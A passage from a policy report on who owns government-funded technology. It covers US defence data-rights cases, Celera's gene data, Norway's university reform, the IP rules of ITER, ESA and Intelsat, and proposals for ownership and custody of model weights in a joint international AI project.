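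The consultants could not say how often firms refused to take part. They called participation the hardest of their questions to measure, and because they went looking for reported refusals, their cases cannot show the rate. Later evidence is no more precise. Sampat (2020), in *The government and pharmaceutical innovation*, notes that several reports in the 1960s and 1970s raised concerns that the health department's policy discouraged drug companies from working with publicly funded researchers. GAO warns in its 2025 report on data rights that asking for more data than a programme needs can raise the programme's cost or lead contractors not to bid, but it does not count the lost bids.

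The risk is real, but it depends heavily on the company's other customers and on whether the government asks for rights to new or existing work.

Harbridge House also studied commercial use of the inventions. Over 70% of the main reasons inventions went unused had to do with limited commercial potential, which no patent policy could have fixed. Ownership mattered more when an invention still needed a lot of private work. For defence inventions, companies spent 56.8% of their own investment on further technical development. For civilian agencies' inventions the figure was 21.1%, because the agencies had usually brought them closer to a finished product. Companies used inventions from the Department of Agriculture and the Tennessee Valley Authority without any exclusive rights. Harbridge House favoured leaving title with the contractor when the contractor had commercial experience and the invention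 needed adapting, and it found little evidence that this harmed competition.

### How a buyer comes to depend on one supplier

The defence data cases are about the opposite mistake, of asking for too little. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (2006) identified seven Army and Air Force systems whose maintenance or purchasing plans ran into trouble because the government lacked data rights. They include the Stryker, whose maker would not sell its technical data, and a radar aircraft for which the Air Force could not invite competing bids for engine coverings. The other five became dependent on their suppliers in different ways:

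| System | Why the government lacked the rights | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 transport aircraft | The Air Force did not expect to do major maintenance itself, and the main contractor had not acquired rights from its own suppliers | The Air Force changed its plans in 2001, but some suppliers refused to provide data |
| F-22 fighter | The Air Force left out some data to reduce the purchase price | It had to negotiate for the data component by component |
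| C-130J transport aircraft | The Air Force bought it as a commercial product | The maker declined to sell the rights in 2005, and the Air Force planned about 90 partnerships with suppliers instead |
| Armoured Humvee | The Army expected to need only a few | Demand rose from 1,407 vehicles to 8,105 in about a year, and the maker would not sell the data that other factories needed |
| M4 carbine | The developer had paid for the 20% of parts that differ from the older M16 rifle | The Army could not invite other companies to make it |

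In most of these cases, the government's choice looked sensible at the time. The buyer has the most leverage over data rights while several companies are still competing for the contract. But the rights cost money, and programme managers are under pressure to spend it on more equipment or better performance. They may also expect the original company to do all the repairs. Once the buyer has chosen a winner and put the equipment into service, the other companies no longer have the drawings, tools or experience to take over. If plans then change, the original company can set its own price or refuse to sell.

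The M4 gives the clearest indication of what this can cost. It shares 80% of its parts with the M16, but the Army estimated that each M4 cost about twice as much, even as it bought more of them. The Army had the rights to the M16 and had used competition to bring its price down. Some of the gap may come from differences between the weapons rather than from data rights. Private money had paid for only a fifth of the M4's parts, but that was enough to prevent competition for the whole weapon.

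GAO found these programmes by asking officials where they had run into problems, and it did not examine whether the original decisions were reasonable. We therefore can't tell from its findings how often the government saved money by not buying the data. Buying all the data would also be expensive, since GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2011) put the possible cost of rights to technical data at $1 billion.

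Congress responded to the 2006 findings by requiring programme managers to assess their long-term data needs, and the Defense Department issued a matching policy in 2007, according to GAO. But when GAO reviewed five programmes in 2025, none of the completed IP strategies covered everything the department's policy required. All five programmes depended on a single supplier for some maintenance. The Army had awarded a five-year support contract for the basic Stryker, worth about $534 million, without competition. On one of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ships, a repair firm would not replace a broken crane motor unless the manufacturer was present, so the crew waited two and a half weeks, which officials considered quick.

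The F-35 is the most expensive example. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that US F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. In June 2025 the programme began a recovery plan that needs an estimated $13.7 billion more than the armed forces had planned to spend through 2031. The plan does not address the shortage of technical data, which GAO has been reporting since 2014.

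Missing data alone did not cause most of that decline. The programme bought too few spare parts, some suppliers cannot make enough of them, and the services accepted new aircraft that were not ready for missions because their software was late. Data matter more for particular repairs, such as some serious corrosion that maintainers cannot fix without the contractor's help. Programme officials told GAO in 2023 that many projects to let the armed forces do more of their own maintenance never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long. The Defense Department agreed in 2014 to write a long-term IP strategy for the aircraft but had not finished it by 2026.

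Buyers can still obtain some of the data rights they lack if they have more business to offer. When the Army wanted a new version of the Stryker with a larger gun, it gave higher ratings to bidders that offered more data rights, and it obtained a full set of technical data for the gun system and its connection to the vehicle. The Navy used its final order of F/A-18s to negotiate a full technical data package for that aircraft. It can share some of the data freely. For other data, the manufacturer gets the first chance to do certain work, such as making new parts, but it can't block repairs, because the Navy may then pass the data to someone else.

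### Two years of restrictions on human genes

The race to sequence the human genome comes closer to an experiment on ownership rules than weapons programmes do, because a public project and a private company released the same kind of information on different terms. With weapons programmes, we cannot observe what would have happened to the same aircraft under different rights.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its sequences online for anyone to use. Celera, a private company, published its own draft in 2001 but kept some control through contracts. Academic researchers could use the data free of charge for noncommercial work. Companies had to pay for access and had to negotiate a licence to sell a product based on the data. Nobody could freely pass the data on. These restrictions were bound to be short-lived, since the public project was due to sequence the same genes by 2003 and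 make them free to use.

Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked research and product development on nearly 28,000 genes up to 2009. Celera had been the first to sequence about 1,700 of them. For each gene, Williams counted publications about its links to human traits and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%. By 2009, about 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with about 5% of the genes that the public project sequenced in the same year.

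Celera's genes may have been studied less because the public project started with the most promising ones. Williams partly addressed this by following the same genes over time. Research on a Celera gene increased once the public project had sequenced it, which is hard to explain if the gene was simply uninteresting. Even so, research on Celera's genes did not catch up with research on the others within the period.

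The study's estimate covers only what happened to genes after sequencing, so it does not show whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition from the company may have pushed the public project to work faster, and Celera might not have sequenced anything if it had expected no control over the results.

The Celera finding also does not apply to intellectual property in general. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications and found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products. The type of protection may explain the difference. Patented inventions are published, and scientists often ignore patents in their research, whereas Celera's customers had to sign an agreement before they could use the data. If so, contract restrictions on access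 could slow later work more than formal ownership does.

### Norway takes rights away from professors

Norway changed who owned university inventions rather than the conditions of access. Until 2003, Norwegian professors owned whatever they invented at work, under the "professor's privilege". Parliament then gave the rights to the universities to get more inventions into use. The universities typically passed a third of any income to the researcher. The new system resembled the American one under the Bayh-Dole Act.

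Hvide and Jones (2018), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, used national records of workers, companies and patents to compare university researchers with similar people outside universities, whom the reform did not affect. Relative to that group, university researchers' rates of starting companies and patenting both fell by about half. The quality of the remaining companies and patents also declined on the study's measures.

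The most likely explanation is that university inventions need a lot of work from their inventors before they are worth anything, and inventors do less of that work when they receive only a third of the income. But the reform also took control away from professors and made them deal with new technology transfer offices. The results cannot show how much of the decline came from the lower income rather than the loss of control or the added bureaucracy. Norway is also a small country where university start-ups were uncommon even before the reform.

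Evidence from US national laboratories, whose ownership rights expanded, points to a similar conclusion. In the 1980s Congress made it easier for laboratories and their operators to own and license inventions. *Reinventing Public R&D* (Jaffe and Lerner, 2001) found that the laboratories obtained far fewer patents per research dollar than the average university at the start of that period, but later roughly matched it. This evidence is weaker than the Norwegian study because a laboratory can file more patents without inventing more.

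### Which findings could carry over to AI models?

Of all these cases, Celera's gene data are the most like model weights. Anyone with a copy could duplicate the data at almost no cost, and Celera lost its advantage within about two years as a free alternative arrived. The harm to later research lasted much longer than the restrictions. A frontier model may lose its lead even faster. US defence contracts give five years of commercial exclusivity by default for mixed-funded work, which could cover most of the model's useful life, and few outside researchers and companies might still want to build on it once they could do so freely.

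But openly releasing a very capable model's weights carries a risk that releasing gene sequences did not, because some people could use the model to cause serious harm and nobody could recall the copies. The Celera result therefore supports giving approved researchers early access more than it supports publishing the weights.

The weapons cases apply partly to AI models. A second company needs far less to run a model than to build an armoured Humvee, so a government with a copy of the weights and a broad licence could respond to a sudden rise in demand much faster than the Army did. The ease of copying also raises the price of that licence, because the original company would face a new competitor almost immediately.

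Dependence on the supplier is worse when a technology ages quickly, as AI models do. The Army can use a vehicle for decades, so one good purchase of technical data keeps much of its value. The data delivered to the F-35 programme are often out of date, and a single set of model weights would be out of date within months. The government would depend on the company again as soon as a better model appeared. Rights to successive versions, or to the training code and know-how needed to make them, would protect the government for longer than permanent rights in one model.

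In deciding whether to take government contracts, AI companies look more like the commercially minded firms in Harbridge House's study than like Rickover's reactor builders. They have large private markets, and a government contract often pays for a small adaptation of something they already own, which is what companies complained about in 1940. They will probably accept broad government rights in an adaptation much more readily than any claim on the base model. A government that insisted on such a claim might still find a contractor, but that contractor might offer an older model or keep its best researchers on other work. The government would have a stronger claim if it supplied the computing power and much of the staff, as OSRD did at its university laboratories.

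The Norwegian result is the hardest to apply to AI. Professors owned their inventions before the reform, whereas engineers at AI companies normally assign theirs to their employer from the start. But many of these engineers hold shares in the company, so they have a personal stake in whether the technology succeeds. If a public project hired the same people on a salary alone, they might decline to join or put less effort into making its research usable. Nobody has tested this for AI, and some engineers might value the public purpose more than the shares, as some of the wartime scientists evidently did.

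## How do international projects divide the rights?

Most of the programmes in the previous section had one government as the customer. When several states pay for the same technology, they also have to agree on what each of them gets, because a contract between one government and a company gives the other states no rights by itself. States usually set out their respective rights in a treaty or a set of common rules. Contracts made under the treaty or rules then require companies to grant the licences that those rights depend on.

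The rules of ITER and the European Space Agency (ESA) are detailed enough to compare. ITER is a fusion experiment whose members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. An annex to its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), covers intellectual property. ESA develops space technology for its member states, mostly through contracts with companies. Its *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014) apply to those contracts.

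In both organisations, whoever does the work usually owns the result. They differ mainly in what everyone else may do with it.

| | ITER: work by a member or its contractor | ITER: work by the organisation's own staff | ESA: contract that ESA pays for in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has title to foreground IP? | The member or its contractor, depending on national law | The ITER Organization | The contractor, with a few exceptions |
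| What licence do members get? | Free use in publicly sponsored fusion research | Free use in fusion research | Free use for ESA's programmes, and a reduced price for their own public space needs |
| What happens to background IP? | The owner keeps it. Members get a free research licence to some of it, but not to trade secrets | The organisation passes on the rights it has managed to acquire | The contractor keeps it. ESA gets a free licence for that project only |
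| Who may exploit the results commercially? | The owner, and other members' companies if they take a licence for fusion | Members' companies, under licence | The contractor, and others at the market price if the contractor has no good commercial reason to refuse |
| What does a departing member keep? | The licences it already has | The licences it already has | The rules do not cover this |

### ITER: free for research, paid for in business

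ITER's members contribute components and staff as well as money. Each member has a domestic agency that contracts with suppliers. New technology is therefore initially spread across seven members and their companies. Without an exchange of licences, a member could pay its share of the reactor and still be unable to build another.

The annex leaves each member to decide, under its own law, whether the state or the company takes title. In the United States, the energy statutes described earlier could apply, so a large American company making a part under a Department of Energy contract might need a waiver to keep its inventions. The other members would get the same licence either way.

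Suppose a Korean company invents a better way to bond tungsten to copper while making heat-resistant tiles for the reactor wall. The other members get an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use the method in publicly sponsored fusion research. A national laboratory in India could use it in its own experiments, and India could sublicense it to others within its territory for the same purpose.

Different rules apply to commercial fusion. If a Japanese company wants to use the bonding method in a power plant, Japan can ask for a commercial licence and pass it on to the company. The Korean side may charge for the licence, but its terms must be at least as good as those it gives anyone else, and it may not deny the licence once it has offered those terms. The Korean company therefore gets no period of exclusivity in the market that the project is meant to create.

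The protection on price is limited because it depends on a comparison with other licences. If the Korean company makes all the tiles itself and has never licensed the method, Japan has nothing to compare the offer with.

For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages the owner to make deals, so the Korean company could license the method to a jet engine maker or refuse to.

The company probably also brought older technology to the job, and the annex treats trade secrets differently from patents. Suppose the tiles contain a cooling channel that the company had already patented, and ITER needs the design to operate or repair the reactor. The other members get a free licence for publicly sponsored fusion research, which they can pass on only to research institutes and universities. But if the company makes the tiles with a secret furnace process, only the ITER Organization gets a free licence,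 and only to build, operate, maintain and repair its own facilities. The Organization has to keep the process confidential and pay compensation for any damage if it misuses the process. A member that wants the process for its own public research has to pay for a licence or buy the tiles, and the Korean side only has to make its best efforts to arrange either.

A company protects an AI model's base weights mainly by keeping them secret, so under rules like ITER's they would probably count as confidential background IP. The central organisation could run the model for the project, but the member states would have no free licence to run it at home.

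ITER's annex covers know-how only if it is documented, much like the US definition of technical data. The organisation can partly make up for this through its staff, some of whom are on secondment from the members. It owns what its staff invent while working there and licenses those inventions to every member. Staff appointments last up to five years at a time, so seconded engineers can eventually take home experience that no licence covers.

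### Making the promises binding on companies

A state can promise other states a licence to its suppliers' technology only if the suppliers have agreed to grant one. In *Stanford v. Roche*, a university similarly could not rely on rights it had never acquired from its own researcher.

The annex therefore requires members to identify their contractors' background IP in good time and to write consistent terms into their contracts. Under a model contract from Fusion for Energy, the agency that handles Europe's share of ITER, the contractor must, on request, license its background IP to the ITER Organization and the other members on the annex's terms. It must also license that IP, on fair and reasonable conditions, to a third party that Fusion for Energy nominates if that party needs it to use the results of the contract.

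ITER's treaty is much weaker on enforcement. If one member believes another has wrongly withheld a licence, the two first consult each other. Either can then ask the chair of ITER's council to mediate, and the chair has about three months to hold a meeting and report. Arbitration happens only if both sides agree. A member determined to refuse could therefore delay indefinitely, though it would risk losing the cooperation of six others whose technology it needs.

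Any member except Euratom, which hosts the project, can give notice to withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years. Licences already granted continue, so the departing member and the remaining members can keep using each other's technology for the licensed purposes. The departing member doesn't get back what it contributed to construction, and if it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also pay its agreed share of decommissioning costs.

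These terms are generous for a slow-moving technology such as fusion. A country that left an AI project on the same terms would keep its rights in existing models, which would soon be out of date, but would have no rights in later ones.

### ESA: the contractor owns it, and the price depends on the use

ESA works on the principle that whoever creates a technology is best placed to exploit it, and its founding convention obliges it to make European industry more competitive. ESA therefore leaves title with the contractor even when the agency has paid the entire cost, and keeps title mainly to what its own staff produce.

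Suppose ESA pays a Spanish company to write software that detects wildfires in satellite images. The second revision of ESA's general contract conditions, which a third has since replaced, sets different terms for different users. ESA's *Fully Funded Contracts (Part II A)* summarises them as four rules:

- ESA, the states taking part in the programme, and companies and other bodies in those states can use the software free of charge for ESA's own programmes.
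- A participating state can use it for its own public needs in space, such as a national fire-watching satellite, at a price below the market rate.
- Universities and research institutes can use it free of charge for noncommercial research, unless this would harm the company's legitimate commercial interests.
- Anyone else pays the market price, and the company can refuse on the same ground.

Portugal could therefore help fund the software through ESA and then have to pay again to use it on a Portuguese satellite. A US agency that had paid for the same work would have at least government purpose rights and owe nothing for its own use. ESA's members accept a narrower licence partly because the contracts also support their own companies, which keep the commercial rights.

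A company that relies on its commercial interests must show every three years that they still apply, unless the contract sets a different interval. Someone who wants access and disputes the company's claim can ask for a binding opinion from a forum that the parties agree on. If they cannot agree on one, the matter goes to ESA. That gives ESA considerable influence, since it has often paid for the work and may want the technology itself.

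### Getting hold of the code and the know-how

ESA's contract conditions also deal with possession, which has caused trouble for US defence programmes. The company normally delivers software as object code, a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read or change. If the contract provides for it, the company deposits the source code with an independent agent, who releases it to ESA if the company becomes insolvent, transfers its rights in the software, or commits a serious breach that it cannot or does not put right within 60 days. ESA can also obtain the source code, in confidence, when it needs to maintain or modify the software for its own programmes.

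An AI company could deposit its weights and training code in the same way. This would protect a joint project if the company collapsed, without giving every member a copy from the start. But the first deposit would soon be out of date, so the company would have to add each new version.

For physical products and designs, ESA has a right of reproduction. It can have another company make something that ESA paid to develop, although it must first offer the work to the original contractor at a fair price. If another company gets the work, the original contractor has to grant the necessary licences and supply any documents, technical assistance and know-how that ESA requires. ESA pays the contractor's expenses.

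This duty to help goes further than the standard US data clauses, which do not oblige anyone to teach a competitor. For an AI model, a similar duty might require a company's engineers to help a second contractor repeat the training run. That help would be worth far more to the project than permission to copy the weights, so an AI company would probably resist it more strongly.

If a contractor fails so badly that ESA ends the contract and gives the work to another company, the original contractor must do everything in its power to let the replacement use the intellectual property it needs. The original contractor cannot charge for this and must pay any fees owed to third parties for the use of their rights.

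### Background IP and the exceptions to contractor ownership

A contractor's background IP stays with the contractor, and ESA may not circulate confidential material about it without written consent. If ESA needs the background IP for the project named in the contract, it gets a free, irrevocable licence to use it there. For a different ESA project, the user pays the market price, and the contractor can refuse access if it has a legitimate commercial reason. When ESA pays only part of the cost, even the licence for the original project is not free, and access is on terms favourable to the contractor, according to ESA's *What is Background Intellectual Property?*.

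Paperwork matters as much here as in a US defence contract. Under the second revision of the conditions, if the company has not identified its background IP by the end of the contract, ESA can treat everything the company used as foreground IP, meaning IP that resulted from the contract. The company can reverse this by producing evidence of what it owned before. If an AI company forgot to list its base model, ESA could treat the whole model as foreground IP until the company produced that evidence.

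ESA can take title from the contractor in a few situations. One concerns "operational software", which controls or checks a space mission from the ground, or calibrates the data that comes back. ESA can claim ownership of this software if it expects several contractors to work on it, or expects to need it for essential purposes for more than five years. It must announce this when it invites bids, so that companies can account for the loss of title in their prices. The contractor gets a free licence to keep using the software for its own purposes.

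The reasoning would apply quite well to a model that a public project intended to keep retraining. If several companies work on the same system in turn, leaving title with the first lets it restrict what the others can do.

A contractor can also lose title if it doesn't use the technology effectively. It must report on its use of the results within three years of ESA's acceptance of the work, and again within ten. If it isn't exploiting them effectively, ESA can look for another company that will, and require the owner to license the results to that company on favourable terms. If ESA finds nobody, it can require the owner to transfer title to ESA. This resembles the first ground for march-in under the Bayh-Dole Act, except that march-in can lead only to a licence, not a transfer of title.

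ESA may also charge a fee when a company sells the results within ten years of acceptance. The fee applies only to sales outside the space sector or outside the participating states, and the total can't exceed what ESA paid for the work. This is a far milder claim than US Commerce Secretary Lutnick's proposal to take half of universities' patent income.

Companies that share the cost of an ESA project get better terms. In principle ESA pays up to half. The contractor again owns the results, as ESA's *Partly Funded Contracts (Part II B)* confirms, and it never owes ESA a fee on its sales. ESA still uses the results free for its own programmes, but the participating states pay a price that reflects the contractor's share of the cost. This is fairer to a company that paid most of the cost than the US defence rule on mixed funding, which ignores how much each side paid.

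ESA's rules on intellectual property don't specify what a state would keep if it left the agency. Its companies would presumably still own what they had created, but the state's own access looks less secure. The free licence goes to "participating states", and the general conditions don't describe it as irrevocable, although several other licences are described that way. A state that wanted to be certain would have to settle this in its withdrawal agreement.

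### Why the two organisations chose differently

ITER is an experiment, and nobody was selling fusion power when its members signed the treaty, so each member lost few sales by giving the other six a free research licence. ESA's contractors already compete for commercial satellite business, and they would have lost customers if a licence had let companies from every member state use the contractors' work for any purpose.

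Both arrangements also depend on a limited field of use. ITER's free licence covers fusion research, and most of ESA's cover space, so a company can give up exclusive rights in that field and still earn money in others. Limiting the field would be much harder for a general-purpose AI model, because the same weights can be used to write software, analyse medical scans and plan a military operation. A licence for "AI research" would cover much of what the company sells, while one restricted to a single public service would give the members little for their money.

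A national government can use different rules for different contracts. The UK government's *IPR Guidance Note* gives civil buyers two options under which the Crown owns the results and two under which the supplier does, and advises them to decide case by case. British defence contracts use separate standard conditions, including DEFCON 703 and DEFCON 705. A treaty organisation has less freedom to vary its terms, because every exception changes what other states get in return for their contributions. ESA's council can still decide that ESA will own the results of a particular activity, or make them freely available worldwide.

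### Intelsat: one company as manager

States set up Intelsat to run a shared network of communications satellites. Its agreement (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) gave a single management contractor a much larger role than any company has at ITER or ESA. The American company Comsat had managed the system under earlier interim agreements and continued to do so at first.

The management contractor recommended research programmes and could carry out the research itself. It also evaluated other companies' bids and negotiated their contracts. It advised Intelsat's board on acquiring, protecting and sharing rights in inventions and technical information. Once the board decided, the contractor arranged to make Intelsat's rights available to "Signatories and others" and signed the licences on Intelsat's behalf. The signatories to the separate operating agreement were governments or the telecommunications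 bodies they designated. Article 17 of that agreement contained the detailed rules on inventions.

This arrangement let members get their licences from one place instead of approaching each supplier. It also created a conflict of interest, because a company that both does research for a project and advises it on who should get the results has a reason to recommend terms that suit itself.

The agreement included some safeguards. The board made the decisions, and any governor could require information from the contractor. Signatories could nominate technical staff, some of whom helped assess satellite designs and specifications. This gave other members an independent view of the contractor's work and probably some practical experience. The contractor received its costs plus a fixed fee, so it could make a profit without owning the inventions.

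A joint AI project with one leading company as its main contractor would face the same conflict more severely, because few outsiders could tell whether the company was withholding its best methods.

### The F-35: partners who depend on one government

The F-35 fighter programme is organised around the United States, its dominant member. The United States and eight partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Turkey) agreed on a memorandum about producing, maintaining and further developing the aircraft. The US Department of State's *Defense* (2013) lists signatures from November 2006 to February 2007. A related memorandum on testing, published by the US government, gives 31 December 2006 as the date the main one took effect.

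The partners worried about access to technology from the start. Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006) reported concerns, especially in Britain, that the United States would not release the stealth and electronics technology that other countries would need to maintain and modify their aircraft. The negotiators intended the new memoranda to allay those concerns.

A memorandum between governments could address only part of the problem, because the US government can pass on only what it has. The US armed forces have struggled to get current technical data for the F-35 from its contractors. If the US government never obtained a set of repair data, a partner country would have to buy it from the company or persuade the US government to do so.

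### Passing American rights to partners

A US agency that had already paid for an AI system might want to contribute it to a joint project. The licence it held would determine whether it could. Government purpose rights would help, because the Department of Defense defines them to cover international defence cooperation and transfers to foreign governments.

| What the US government holds | Can it share the material with a partner government? |
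|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Yes, for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | Yes, for US government purposes but not commercial ones |
| Limited rights in technical data | Only for evaluation or information, and not detailed manufacturing data |
| Restricted rights in software | The standard licence does not provide for it |
| A commercial licence | Only if the licence permits it |
| The usual patent licence | Only for work on behalf of the United States, unless the contract adds a right to sublicense |

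Government purpose rights do not settle whether a foreign partner may use the material for its own purposes. The US government may authorise a recipient to use the material "for United States Government purposes". Japan's use of a shared model in a project to which the United States was a party would clearly qualify. If Japan also used the model to run its own tax office, the US government would have to argue that the original transfer was enough to make this a US purpose. The company could reply that it had granted rights to one government and was now supplying two. Both readings are possible, so a contract for a system that might go to partners should list what the partners may do with it.

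International partners are in a much worse position when the base model is privately funded. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company from earlier, has delivered its base weights with restricted rights and a government-funded adaptation as a separate file with unlimited rights. The United States could give its partners the adaptation, but they could not use it without the base. The standard restricted licence has no equivalent of the exception that lets foreign governments see some limited-rights data, so the partners would have to get their own licences from Larkfield, or the US government would have to negotiate a wider one.

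For patent rights under research and development contracts with large companies, the Department of Defense normally uses clause 252.227-7038, which leaves title with the contractor. A variant, Alternate I, lets the government sublicense foreign governments and international organisations. Contracting officers use it when a treaty or executive agreement requires the United States to acquire patent rights for a foreign government, or when the agency head decides, at the time of award, that having the right to sublicense would be in the national interest.

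The agency head can base that decision on a future agreement as well as an existing one, so an agency could include the variant in an AI research contract years before any joint project existed. If it waited until the partners had signed a treaty, the company would already hold its patents on the ordinary terms and could ask for money to change them. Contracting officers also add Alternate II to long-term contracts when they need it to carry out agreements that the government has yet to make.

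The clause applies only to large companies. A different patent clause covers small firms and nonprofits, so an agency planning to share results from both kinds of contractor would have to check each contract.

### When export controls block a licensed transfer

A partner with a valid licence may still be unable to get the technology. Export control laws let a state block technology from leaving its territory or reaching foreigners, even when the owner consents.

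ITER's treaty requires members to grant each other licences, but nothing in it requires a member to transfer equipment or technology in breach of its own export control laws. India could therefore have a permanent, royalty-free right to use an American invention in fusion research and still be unable to obtain the drawings. Members are to consult each other about such problems, but the exporting state makes the final decision. Members may use what they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes.

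ESA adds a step before national controls apply. A company that wants to transfer technology from an ESA programme to a recipient outside the member states must tell ESA, which refers the proposal to a Technology Transfer Board. The company must wait for the board's recommendation even though it owns the technology. The board considers ESA's peaceful purposes, the company's competitiveness, and whether ESA's members would get anything comparable in return. It then sends its recommendation to the national export authority. If ESA owns the technology, the board must authorise the transfer. ESA treats other international organisations as outside its members' territory, so a company would have to follow the same procedure to transfer ESA-funded technology to a new international AI body.

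Export licensing was a problem for the F-35 programme even though the partners had a formal agreement, a shared aircraft and a close military relationship with the United States. Sharing information with the partners required many separate authorisations. In 2006 GAO reviewed what the US government was doing to speed up licences for the programme.

An AI project would need approvals more often than an aircraft programme, because its main product is information and its engineers would constantly exchange new versions. US export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. If American, British and Japanese engineers worked on the same training run, some of them might need authorisation to open the code. If each new checkpoint required a new licence, the foreign partners could always be working with an older model than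 their American colleagues.

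## Who should own the results of a joint AI project?

Export licences would limit what a partner could receive from a joint AI project, but the members would first have to agree on who owned what. No government has yet negotiated this for a frontier model. A much smaller case is under way at CERN, the particle physics laboratory run by a group of mostly European states. Constantin's *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (2026) reports that CERN signed a statement of intent with the AI company Mistral in October 2026 to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. Few people outside physics would want such a model, so who owns it matters less than who owns a model that can write software or plan a cyberattack.

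### What the proposals specify

Most proposals for a joint frontier project cover membership and voting in detail but ownership only briefly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would sign nondisclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and would promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. Member states would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific breakthroughs such as new medical treatments.

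The MAGIC proposal does not mention who would have title to the weights or code, or what would happen to models that companies already own. The facility would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, so it would need either a licence from their owners or a law that let it take them.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, recommends copying the early structure of Intelsat, the satellite body. From 1964, Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, and the United States held about 60% of the votes. The paper leaves benefit-sharing and the spread of dangerous technology to future work and does not discuss who would own model weights.

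A follow-up, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty under which the project would own the intellectual property in its work, including the models. Transferring that property to a private company would take a two-thirds majority. The project would hire one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

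The draft covers "work done by" the project, but the hired companies would do most of the development, and a company could claim that its own engineers' work fell outside that phrase. The draft also does not address the base models and code that a contractor would bring, or what happens if a member withdraws. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

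European proposals for a "CERN for AI" concentrate on access. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, suggest three stages that depend on how dangerous a model is:

- The institution would publish its early models for anyone to use.
- Once publication became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified companies in return for funding.
- If a model posed extreme security risks, the institution would keep the weights and sell access through its own service.

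This plan assumes that the institution has the right to license its models. That would be easy to arrange for work by its own staff, but much of the research would take place at universities and companies.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is one proposal aimed at countries other than the United States and China. It would protect each participant's existing intellectual property and have participants share what they develop together, including trade secrets. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The paper also suggests that members could receive licensing rights in proportion to the money, computing power, data or staff they contribute.

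*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work among national organisations, which could be companies or public laboratories. They would share the expensive general training, and each would own and run the versions it adapted for its own country. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes making the shared base models freely available, which would leave little to dispute but would give up control of the copies.

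AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop in Paris where about 30 researchers and partners drew up an initial architecture for building frontier models through a consortium. Governments have so far asked for less than joint development. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would need access to models but would not have to own them.

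### Four arrangements

**The company owns the model and the project gets a licence.** *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* makes the best case for this. Companies would develop AGI under government rules, which a government can impose without owning the model. Investors from many countries would hold shares in the companies and be protected against expropriation. Supporters argue that this is more practical than a new international laboratory, especially if AGI is close, because the companies, investors and regulators already exist. The paper also argues for a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people built or paid for under the existing rules.

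**The project owns the model and licenses it back to the company.** States that pay for a training run can insist on the right to change contractors, decide how the model should behave and use it for work that has no commercial market. The company still earns a fee and can sell products under its licence. The European Space Agency takes title to some mission software for a similar reason.

**The parties split ownership by asset.** The company keeps the models and code it brought, the project owns what the joint work produces, and each state owns its national version. Tan and colleagues compare this to aviation, where Airbus builds aircraft and national airlines own and fly them. Each party controls what it needs most, and none has to give up everything to join.

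**The project has sole custody, and nobody may copy the weights without joint consent.** Supporters of this arrangement care less about who legally owns the weights, because a thief or a government that seizes a data centre could use them without owning them. Under Forethought's plan, the project would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each of nine founding states part of the decryption key. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

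Sole custody concerns possession, so a project could combine it with any of the other three arrangements. A company could even hold title to weights it was unable to copy.

### Would the leading companies join, and could the project replace them?

Companies would accept the first arrangement most readily. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists intellectual property protection and lighter regulation among the incentives for firms to join public-private partnerships. Companies would be less willing to accept project ownership. They refused some wartime contracts in 1940 over a similar patent clause, and the leading AI companies have large private markets to protect.

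Forethought replies that states could offer companies something better than the private market does. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and member states would ban frontier training outside it. A company would then have to choose between a share of the project and no frontier work. That would probably bring companies in, though in large part because of the ban. Without it, a company might send the project its second-best researchers.

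Split ownership requires less pressure on the company, which risks only its claim to new work. The company could also accept sole custody if it could sell access to the model through the project's servers. OpenAI has shown some openness to government operation of its technology. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI proposed that the US government run frontier AI on infrastructure free of the big cloud companies' constraints. But that proposal concerned one government's defence work, so it is weak evidence of what ownership terms OpenAI would accept from several governments.

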